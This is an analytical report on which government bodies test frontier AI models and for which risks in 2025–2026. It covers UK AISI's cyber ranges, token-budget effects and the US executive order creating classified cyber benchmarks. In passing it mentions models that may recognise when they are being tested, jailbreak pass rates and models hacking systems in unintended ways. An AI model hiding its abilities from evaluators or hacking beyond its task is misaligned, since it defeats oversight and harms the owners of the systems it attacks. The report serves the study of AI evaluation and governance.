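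### Which tests governments could leave to developers

Hong and colleagues ran their trial outside government, with partial funding from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body. Groups outside government can therefore do some important biology research, so government testers could spend their few days on something else.

In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) suggest first identifying who is able to develop a test, which depends on expertise, money, access to the model and, for some subjects, a security clearance. They then suggest choosing the most suitable of those candidates based on speed, independence and whether a government could tell if the test didn't work. Their proposals concern the design of tests, but they point out that designing, running and interpreting a test are often hard to separate.

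They give three examples:

| Test | Main considerations | Who should develop it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a model can give detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons | May need classified information and deep access to the model | Government |
| Whether a model helps people make biological weapons using unclassified information | Needs rare expertise, but probably no secrets | Outside groups with public funding, and possibly developers |
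| Whether people can misuse a model for cyber attacks, tested without access to its inner workings | Plenty of expertise outside government, and mostly unclassified information | Outside groups with public funding, and possibly developers |

In the last two cases, Thurnherr and colleagues would consider requiring developers to produce tests if others could verify them. The group included people from UK AISI, Apollo Research and SecureBio, which all had an interest in how governments divide this work, but its proposals still give much of the work to others.

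On these criteria, governments should handle nuclear risk testing, and OpenAI seems to agree. Chemical and biological testing can be shared. Developers can run the routine question sets, and a government can repeat a sample to check the results. Outside groups can run trials with volunteers. The government should keep the tests that depend on secret knowledge. It should probably also keep the attempts to get past safeguards, because a company has less reason to look hard for failures in its own product just before launch.

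Manipulation is a better risk to leave to developers, at least before release. The evidence comes largely from how people use a model, and companies hold that data. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) gives this as a reason for companies to study the wider effects of the AI products they build. But the government still needs some way to see the data later, so it can check whether developers looked and what they found.

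It is hardest to decide who should test for autonomy. Developers know how they trained a model and can watch it work inside the company for months, while an outsider may get three days. But developers also have the most to lose from a bad result, and a clean result is hard to verify if the model can recognise a test. This trade-off between ability and independence often arises with other risks too, because developers hold most of the data, logs and model access that testers need, as *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out.

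### Developers as their own judges

A company with a threshold framework writes the rules, interprets them and decides whether its own models comply. Fortune (2026) describes a dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first OpenAI model to reach "High" in cyber. Safety experts said OpenAI had released it without the misalignment safeguards its policy required. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which GPT-5.3-Codex had not been shown to do. Nobody outside the company had the authority to decide which reading was correct.

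Developers sometimes decide against their own commercial interests. The precautions of 2025 cost money and made the models less convenient for some legitimate users. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says the company has held back GPT-6.1 Astra and paused some internal training to meet its safety standards. But the reviewers it names for such decisions are the company's own Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Anthropic's current policy partly addresses the need for outside review by setting rules for choosing external reviewers and giving them access.

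The companies can also change the rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections. Earlier versions included a promise to pause if the company couldn't put those protections in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic later clarified that it could still pause when the policy didn't require it, but outside testers can rely on that much less than on a requirement to pause.

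OpenAI has made similar changes. In April 2025 it replaced a policy under which it had said it would not release a model with more than "medium" risk (Fortune, 2025). The new version let OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Some safety experts praised the new version's clearer categories, while others were worried. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the policy again (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). Around the same time the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI said the team still existed (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026).

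Some rewriting of these policies is sensible, because the first ones dated from 2023, when companies knew much less about what their models would be able to do. Google DeepMind's revisions also lengthened its list, by adding manipulation and earlier warning levels. But a government that chose its tests only from these policies would have dropped persuasion for OpenAI's models in April 2025 and taken it up for Google DeepMind's that September, although people had presumably not become more or less susceptible to persuasion in between. Legal duties on developers make some of this rewriting harder, and they are the reason an OpenAI policy covers manipulation again.

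Governments can depend less on developers by setting their own thresholds, which UK AISI said in October 2024 it was trying to do, but they still need access to the models. Ticong reports that Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic declined to give UK AISI before release, is the same underlying model as the publicly available Claude Fable 5.1, but lets vetted researchers do sensitive biology and cyber work that the public version blocks. UK AISI therefore could not check before release what the model could do in biology without those blocks.

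## Claude Mythos Preview and the rise of cyber testing in 2026

In the joint tests of late 2024, no model solved any of the hacking challenges that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had taken over an entire simulated company network, a job the institute thought would take a human expert about 20 hours. Within two months, the US had issued Executive Order 14409, which called for classified tests with a threshold for cyber abilities alone. UK AISI also began building harder cyber tests.

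### A network attack in 32 steps

Most of UK AISI's cyber tests are hacking challenges that each involve one or two skills. No model could complete the expert-level ones before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. A real attack requires dozens of steps across many machines, so the institute had also built two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack.

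One range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network. The model starts with access to the network and attempts a 32-step attack, from scouting the network to taking full control of it. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of its 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps across all 10. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

Mythos Preview failed on the other range, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial equipment. The failure is little evidence of whether it can attack such equipment, because it got stuck on the ordinary computers that came first.

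Both ranges were easier than most real targets because they had no human defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

In May the institute reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer version of the same model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

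Ten attempts per version are too few to show that a version with six completions is better than one with three. If both versions of Mythos Preview had a 45% chance of finishing on each attempt, each would get three or fewer completions about 27% of the time and six or more about 26% of the time. Cooling Tower is better evidence of improvement, because no model had finished it before. This is a problem for testers with a few days before a release, because they often get an early version and the final one may be noticeably more capable.

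### How fast cyber skills are growing

UK AISI also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can do. It estimates how long each hacking challenge would take a human expert, then works out the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, this length was 16 minutes.

In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, tasks would become almost three times as long at the slower rate and almost six times as long at the faster one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted, though UK AISI could not tell whether their results were the start of a faster trend or a single jump.

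Other researchers found similar results. UK AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data on software tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 two or three months ahead.

The doubling times are still quite uncertain:

- UK AISI had timed human experts on only a little over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.
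- Only six tasks were as long as eight hours, and the longest was 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the tests could not show where it would start to fail.
- The estimates rest on a small number of models. Leaving out any one of them moves the 4.7-month figure only slightly, to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.
- The institute capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. This keeps results comparable over the years but understates what newer models can do.

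### Harder tests, and more of them

UK AISI has not published a ranking of the risk domains it tests, so outsiders have to judge how much priority cyber has gained from what the institute builds and reports. In April it warned that undefended cyber ranges would soon be too easy to tell the best models apart. It then built a series of harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency.

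The hardest cyber range so far is Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), it has software that automatically looks for attacks, and its builders planted no route for the model to find. The model starts without any login details and must recover a scrambled form of an administrator's password. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 out of 11 and 12 out of 12.

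Zero Energy still had no human defenders, and the institute had switched off one standard Windows protection because it didn't work well in the simulation. A faulty router setting also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. These are serious limits, but Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, points out in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that many real company networks may be less secure than this one.

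The public record probably overstates the lead of cyber testing over biology testing. UK AISI publishes detailed cyber scores but very little about its biology work, so it could have doubled its biology testing in 2026 without outsiders noticing.

### Why cyber tests fit into a few days

A program can score a cyber test by checking whether the model found the hidden text or, on a cyber range, by counting the steps the model completed. Testers don't need people to grade essays or agree on whether a plan would work.

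Cyber testers can also run a real attack without hurting anyone. UK AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access, so the models could attack the simulated company in any way. Biology testers can't let volunteers make a dangerous virus, so the trial with 153 novices had to use safer tasks.

Cyber tests are also quick to repeat. Testers can start ten copies of a network at once and reset them afterwards, whereas repeating the trial with novices would take another eight weeks in a laboratory.

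Finally, the government can send cyber results to the NCSC, which helped review Zero Energy's security before the test and afterwards urged British organisations to reconsider their risks. A cyber finding can therefore be useful even if the developer ignores it. Biology has equivalents, such as health agencies, but they can't protect people from a new pathogen with something as simple as a software update.

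Much of this convenience comes from building the ranges in advance. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, but it "was solved the first time we used it", UK AISI said in The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. If a range is too easy, the testers can't build another before the release.

The runs are getting longer too. Help Net Security reports a median of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. Testers can run many attempts side by side, but if they discover a fault in the set-up two days into a three-day window, they have no time to start again.

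### What a small budget hides

A model may score low on a cyber test only because the tester stopped it too early. UK AISI argued this in its briefing *More compute, more capability*, which MLex reported on 3 July in *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). The institute also argued that a curve showing how the score rises with more compute describes a capability better than a single number.

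The main data come from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), which tested six models with large token budgets on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. It also includes earlier UK AISI results for ten models on 71 hacking challenges and five models on The Last Ones. Models made five attempts at each task. When a model's working memory filled up, it summarised its earlier work and carried on. The researchers recorded how many tokens each model had used when it first got the right answer, so they could work out what it would have scored with any smaller budget.

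On the hacking challenges, all ten models were still improving at the cap of 50 million tokens per attempt. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March study with the security company Irregular, had found that models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. No model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens.

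The token cap matters most for long tasks. The institute found that a model needs thousands of tokens for a task a person could finish in a minute and millions for an hour's task, and would need billions for a week's work. A low cap cuts off the hardest tasks first, so a tester may record a failure when the model only ran out of tokens.

Raising the token cap from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the length of task the best recent models could do with 80% reliability from about two hours to 14. It also made the past year's trend in task length about 60% steeper. If the same correction applied to the 4.7-month doubling time, it would fall to about three months. But the longest task in UK AISI's set in May was 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation unless the institute has since added longer tasks.

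More computing doesn't help on every test. On the medical benchmark, every model's performance levelled off within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens. Even in cyber, the newer version of Mythos Preview levelled off on The Last Ones before reaching 100 million tokens. UK AISI thinks extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying an attack. This was easy in the cyber tests because the model received confirmation when it succeeded. That is fairly realistic, since a hacker can usually tell whether a break-in has worked, but someone following a biological protocol may not know for days whether it has worked.

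### Dividing computing between domains

The bill for all this is modest for a government. At the 50-million cap, one attempt at a hacking challenge cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, according to UK AISI. The Decoder gives about $85 for a full 100-million-token range run with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Multiplying these and the Zero Energy figures by the number of attempts gives a rough idea of what testing one model involves:

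| Test | Tokens | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 71 hacking challenges, 5 attempts each, low cap (2.5 million) | Up to 0.9 billion | Not published |
| The same challenges, high cap (50 million) | Up to 17.8 billion | $3,600 |
| The Last Ones, 10 attempts | Up to 1 billion | $850 |
| Zero Energy, 12 attempts by GPT-6.2 Astra | About 0.9 billion | $2,000 |

Speed is the harder limit. Using 17.8 billion tokens in a week requires about 1.8 million a minute, day and night. The real total would be lower because attempts that succeed stop early, but some testers already complain of slow connections that they share with others.

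Suppose a team can use 4 billion tokens before a release (an invented figure) and wants to test cyber and autonomy. It starts by running all 71 hacking challenges with the low cap, which leaves 3.1 billion. Five attempts at a single challenge with the high cap can use up to 250 million, so repeating 12 of the challenges that the model failed could leave only about 100 million for autonomy, while repeating six would leave at least 1.6 billion.

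The team doesn't know which failures more compute would fix. The best guess is the longest tasks, because they need the most tokens. But extra tokens on those tasks would not have helped with Mythos Preview, which solved all six of the longest challenges under the low token cap. The spare tokens would have been better used on a cyber range.

The team could also lower the token cap. The success rate rises by about the same amount each time the budget doubles. In UK AISI's illustration, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, or about five percentage points for each doubling. Halving the cap from 50 million to 25 million would then lower the success rate by about five points and free half the cyber tokens for autonomy tests. But the lost successes would mostly be on the hardest tasks, and a government would worry most about a model that can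 do those.

Autonomy testing competes with cyber testing for tokens because both involve long coding tasks. Biology testing competes less because its slowest tests depend on volunteers and experts, but written biology questions may still need a large token budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, McFadyen and colleagues found that increasing the budget from 64,000 to 5 million tokens raised scores by about 12 percentage points. They did not test questions about dangerous biology, so nobody yet knows how much a small budget would understate a model's ability to answer them.

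UK AISI is trying to find the smallest budget that gives a reliable answer for each kind of task, and to predict the results of large-budget runs from small-budget ones. Either would help a team that has only a few days to test. Until then, a team that raises its cyber budget whenever the score is still rising could easily use up all its resources.

### OpenAI's ratings, from "High" to "Critical"

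OpenAI's cyber ratings of its own models rose during the same months. In February 2026 GPT-5.3-Codex became its first model rated "High", and GPT-5.6 Sol later received the same rating. In August OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached "Critical", the highest level in its framework, and in September it rated the model Critical.

A model can reach that level in two ways. It can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. Or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

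Irregular, which also tested Astra, found it dangerous but not quite that capable. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws, and solved all of Irregular's short challenges in network attack and in finding vulnerabilities. It scored 52% on evading detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, and never succeeded against a fully hardened target. OpenAI may still be right, because the two companies may have different standards for "hardened" and OpenAI also had its own tests. UK AISI's later results on Zero Energy fit the second definition better, though they came from a simulated network.

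The ratings don't explain why cyber rose in the spring. UK AISI's results on Mythos Preview came four months before OpenAI's warning about Astra, and they concerned another company's model. The framework also doesn't explain why the institute kept testing what Astra could do after September, when the model's rating could go no higher. By then, the useful test under the framework was of the safeguards. OpenAI said Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so about one in 12 still got through. UK AISI ran Zero Energy with the cyber safeguards disabled. The NCSC learned from this what British networks might soon face, though OpenAI learned little about the safeguards.

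### Greatest harm, nearest harm or easiest to measure

The worst-case harm from a biological attack did not shrink in 2026. On 5 December Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, still listed chemical and biological weapons among the "potentially catastrophic risks" of AI, alongside attacks on critical infrastructure (CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*). If governments ranked domains only by their worst case, they would have had little reason to move cyber ahead of chem-bio.

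The likelihood of harm did change. In the invented ten-day example, cyber ranked second to chem-bio. Raising cyber's chance of a serious danger from 20% to above 30% would rank it first at the same severity. A tester could reasonably have made that adjustment after a model took over a whole network by itself.

The harm also looked likely to come soon. In November 2026 the NCSC warned that Britain would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years (NCSC's *Cyber chief*). It had received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks in the year to August, 80 of them nationally significant, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. Those figures cover all cyber attacks, so they don't show how many involved AI.

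Models that anyone can download provide better evidence. In July UK AISI found that the best of these were only four to five months behind the leading closed models on its hacking challenges, down from six to ten months in 2025. The Decoder puts the gap on the ranges at about seven months. A 100-million-token run with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, one of the downloadable models, cost $1.19. If the gap stays about the same, defenders have roughly half a year after a worrying test result before anyone can use a similar model without the developer's safeguards. A result that comes a few months late would leave them little of that time.

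Ease of measurement only partly explains when governments moved cyber up. Cyber was already easy to test in 2024, when it had the most thorough tests in the joint reports, but governments did not put it first then. Ease of measurement does explain why they noticed Mythos Preview's jump in cyber ability within days. If the model had been equally far ahead in helping beginners with laboratory work, a trial might not have shown it until the next model was out. Governments may therefore have moved cyber up partly because they saw worrying results there first.

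Cyber has since become harder to measure. The old challenges no longer separate the best models, a new range takes months to build, and a single run can last nearly two days. UK AISI is still planning a new version of Zero Energy, with separate tests for an attacker who starts outside the network and one who is already inside, which suggests that testers did not choose cyber mainly for convenience. But UK AISI has also spent three years hiring cyber specialists and building tools for them, so it might continue this work even if another risk became more urgent.

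## The US order for classified cyber tests, June 2026

UK AISI's staff decided to build harder cyber tests after Mythos Preview. In the US, President Trump made that decision for the testers when he signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026.

### How section 3 works

Section 3 of the order deals with testing, and its text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cyber defence agency, CISA, 60 days to set up a process with these steps:

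1. The three agencies write a classified benchmark, or standard set of tests, for "advanced cyber capabilities". They also set the threshold at which a model counts as a covered frontier model.
2. The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting CISA, the Defense Department, the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy in the White House.
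3. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Trump specified that the section does not authorise mandatory licences or permits for new AI models, so developers can decline to take part in the last three steps. The commerce secretary, who oversees CAISI, has a say in designing the process, but the NSA's director does not have to consult the secretary about a designation. The order does not mention CAISI.

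The order allows up to thirty days for testing, with no minimum. The maximum is more than four times the week that CAISI had for its biology tests of Claude Opus 4.6. The period ends when trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If only partners had the model for the next month, the government would have about two months in total to test it, and its findings could still affect the public release.

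Trump had planned to sign a longer version on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. According to the lobbying firm BGR, that draft allowed up to 90 days of access, while some industry officials had wanted 14. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* mentions an earlier draft that would have made the reviews compulsory. BGR found only one other notable change between May and June, a larger role for the commerce secretary. The arguments seem to have been about how long and how binding the reviews would be, while the choice of cyber stayed the same.

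### One risk domain, chosen in advance

Cyber is the only risk domain in Section 3. The rest of the order is about defending government networks, fixing software flaws and prosecuting computer crime, so chem-bio, nuclear and autonomy risks don't appear there either.

In the invented ten-day example, a team compared five domains and gave its spare days to whichever looked most worrying. A team working under section 3 couldn't do that, because its instructions are to measure hacking. If it had a model for 30 days and noticed on the second day that the model gave unusually good advice about growing viruses, it could warn another agency but couldn't switch its own testing to viruses. It could still choose which kinds of attack to test and how much computing to use on each.

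The cyber test also determines which models the government gets under the scheme. Developers offer the 30 days only for covered models, and only cyber skill makes a model covered. A model trained mostly on DNA and protein sequences could be extremely dangerous in biology and never qualify. This matters less for general-purpose models, because those best at hacking are usually very capable at other things too. The order doesn't forbid agencies from testing a covered model for other risks while they have it. But it allows limits on how the government uses a model, and a developer could ask the government to use its model only for cyber testing.

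The benchmark also measures only what a model can do, so a model that breaks into systems without being asked would score no higher than an equally skilled model that waits for instructions.

Trump decided which risk to test first before any tester could, but his mandate doesn't explain why he chose cyber. The obvious reason is Mythos Preview. In late April the National Cyber Director's office held two meetings with companies and trade groups about the security risks of such models, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). The office was also discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety testing of AI used by federal, state and local government.

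The choice may also reflect which officials were involved. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, pushed hardest for security reviews, and Bessent's department deals with banks that fear hackers. Health or biodefence officials might have listed more risks.

In a 2024 memorandum, President Biden had instructed the NSA to run classified cyber tests. Trump's order added a threshold and a period of access. Three days later, Trump cancelled the memorandum, including its instructions for classified tests of other risks.

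### CAISI loses its public reports

The order also related to a dispute within the government. In May, Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) cited a Washington Post report that spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed about who should evaluate models.

A week after Trump signed the order, The Wall Street Journal published an article that Hindustan Times republished as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Unnamed people told the Journal that Cairncross and other officials had directed CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order. CAISI was still testing models internally. The White House had also made CAISI take down its announcement of the May testing agreements. Some officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI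 was already doing.

Most of this account comes from anonymous sources who may have had a side in the dispute. A White House spokeswoman said the whole administration was working closely together. But other news coverage supports the main claim, and in August Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

Republican senator Ted Budd had objected by the end of June. In his *CAISI Letter* (2026), he called the NSA's cyber expertise critical but asked the White House to let CAISI keep working and, as far as possible, publishing. He argued that open findings help outside researchers, and that CAISI had warned American companies in its reports about security flaws in Chinese models.

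CAISI has published at least one assessment since. By late November, NIST's page for the centre listed an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, a week after the Journal's article. This seems to conflict with the Associated Press's November report that the centre had stopped publishing research. The listing may have gone up after that report, or the White House may allow reports on Chinese models while holding back those on American ones. The second explanation would fit CAISI's remit, which includes assessing the AI of hostile countries. The GLM-5.2 assessment was not a pre-deployment test, because anyone could already download the model.

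*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) cites two former officials who said that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The head of NIST was also serving as CAISI's acting director. Some people think being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and money. Critics fear that officials will alter or mute its findings to please the industry. The arrangement would also let the White House change CAISI's testing priorities with a phone call, leaving outsiders no public document like the 2025 mandate to compare.

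### The framework of August 2026

The agencies finished their framework by the 1 August deadline. A White House official confirmed this but did not explain what the tests would measure or how the government would report results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The next day, officials went through the rules with leading AI companies. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reported that the framework might never become public.

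The rules may not have been quite final. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that people at the meeting were still discussing whether they needed another meeting. Cairncross, Bessent and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, were leading the work together, and the White House had not put any one official in charge.

At the meeting, Trump's advisers told the companies that the tests would not cover open-weight models, which people can download and modify, according to two sources cited in CNA's *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models*. The same day, Cairncross told a cybersecurity conference that the government wanted the world to prefer American open-source AI, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026).

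The exemption matters little for Chinese models, because their developers would probably not volunteer and US agencies can download the models after release, as CAISI could with GLM-5.2. It is harder to defend for American open-weight models. After a bad result, a company can withdraw a closed model or add safeguards, but it can't recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so only a test before release could prevent the harm.

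Later in August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted "access to all the models". In Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026), he did not name any participating company or say whether the NSA had received an unreleased model. The NSA is not publicly known to have designated any covered frontier model, and Trump did not require it to announce designations. GPT-6 Astra would be a strong candidate, since OpenAI rates it "Critical" for cyber.

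### How voluntary the tests are

Developers can't opt out of the label, even if they decline to give the government early access. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, which favours light regulation, complained in Breaking Defense (2026) that the NSA assigns the label using a classified benchmark that companies can't see or contest. This is mainly a problem for released models, which the NSA can test without permission. The agency would struggle to run its benchmark on an unreleased model unless the developer handed the model over.

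高 reports a broader objection from Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University. She regards the scheme as a form of soft compliance, because a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides its model is a security risk.

Two events in June support her. The Commerce Department barred Anthropic from sharing its two most powerful models with foreign nationals, and the company temporarily switched both off, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting*. Later that month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few partners, and officials approved each partner. Neither intervention depended on a designation, since the agencies hadn't yet finished the benchmark.

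Defense One reports that parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 because of the Commerce Department's dispute with Anthropic. Both OpenAI and Anthropic disliked what they saw as inconsistent reviews and hoped the August framework would make the reviews more predictable. Five Democratic senators asked Trump to work with Congress on a permanent testing law instead.

### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

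On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord on AI safety (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies agreed to monitor their models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers during training and use. They also agreed to ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. Such hacking is part of autonomy risk.

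This list is longer than the one in the June order, but it assigns no work to government testers. Each company is to have an internal team that checks its controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives their reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government does not appoint the auditor and that the accord sets no common testing method. A company could comply with either a long, careful biology test or a short set of multiple-choice questions.

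On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026)). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The Force coordinates policy across the government and does not test models. Its remit includes biological threats, the water supply, energy, banking, transport and civil liberties, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. It is also considering whether the law should require AI companies to report security breaches. Clayton made incident reporting a central priority in remarks reported in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

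At its first meeting, in mid-October, the Force asked the president's council of science advisers to study three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and control of models, according to *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) in the conservative outlet RedState. The Force has 120 days to report to Trump, or until around 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement.

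By December 2026, then, the US had four overlapping arrangements:

| Arrangement | Risks named | Who tests | Who gets the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's mandate | Cyber, biosecurity, chemical weapons | CAISI | Developers and officials; rarely the public since June 2026 |
| Executive Order 14409 | Cyber | NSA, CISA and the Treasury | Officials; developers "as appropriate" |
| September accord | Cyber, biosecurity, chemical threats, unintended hacking | Developers and their outside auditors | A committee of each company's board |
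| Super Intelligence Force | Cyber and infrastructure, biosecurity, control of models, among others | Nobody; it studies the risks | The president |

### Who tests for biological risk now

CAISI, whose mandate has not changed, probably still has this job within the US government. According to NIST's page, it is also directed to work with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, so it can presumably still borrow their experts.

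Classified biology testing is more doubtful. It is unclear whether the Energy Department ever started the pilot project Biden asked for. The department could still do this testing under its general powers, but it no longer has a public deadline.

A developer with a new model might therefore give the government up to 30 days for cyber tests under the order, and perhaps a week for biology tests under its agreement with CAISI. The NSA is also far larger than CAISI. The gap is little evidence of which danger officials think is greater, because nobody seems to have decided how much time biology should get. Trump's order increased the resources for cyber testing but did not change those for biology.

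Outsiders also have little way to check that the biology tests still happen, because the remaining public evidence comes largely from developers' system cards and private testers.

### The case for a narrow, secret test

Officials who wanted to act on the best evidence available in spring 2026 had good reason to start with cyber. The cyber threat was real and recent, and Trump could point to Mythos Preview as evidence of it, whereas the evidence that AI helps beginners in a biology laboratory was still weak.

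The narrow order was also quick to carry out, and the agencies had a framework within 60 days. Biden had allowed 210 days just to plan classified chem-bio tests, so adding biology would probably have delayed everything else. Cairncross argues that speed matters because conventional regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours. That is an exaggeration, but several of the cyber tests described earlier did become too easy within a year. However, the government has not shown publicly that it has used the framework to test a model.

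Secrecy has some practical advantages. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) opposes much of the order but accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. It also stops developers from training a model on the questions, deliberately or by accident. The NSA can also use software flaws that nobody else knows about, which would lose their value if it published them.

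OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, supported the order for a related reason. In IBM's *White House order creates classified benchmark for advanced AI models*, he said the government can see security threats and use classified systems that companies can't, while companies understand the models. OpenAI also wanted CAISI to have more money and responsibility, so its support for the order was not simply a choice of the NSA over CAISI.

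### One agency, one standard

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that nobody outside the process knows enough to catch a mistake.

The mistake could be as ordinary as stopping each attempt too early, which UK AISI found can make a model look much weaker. Suppose the NSA sets its threshold at 60% and stops each attempt after 2.5 million tokens. A model might score 45% and avoid designation when it would have scored 65% with a higher limit. UK AISI published its token limits, so other researchers could point out the problem, but an error in the NSA's classified tests could last for years.

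Liu proposes that the Defense Department bring in federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. They have cleared staff and secure buildings, and they take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. The government would still make the final decision. Using these centres would help with technical errors, but they are less independent of the government than of the companies, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, pays for much of their work.

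The NSA also wants to use the models it judges. Defense One, citing The New York Times, reports that the agency has been trying out Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to look for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. This gives its staff relevant experience, but it also gives the agency an interest in getting powerful hacking models early, and perhaps in keeping them from others for longer than safety requires.

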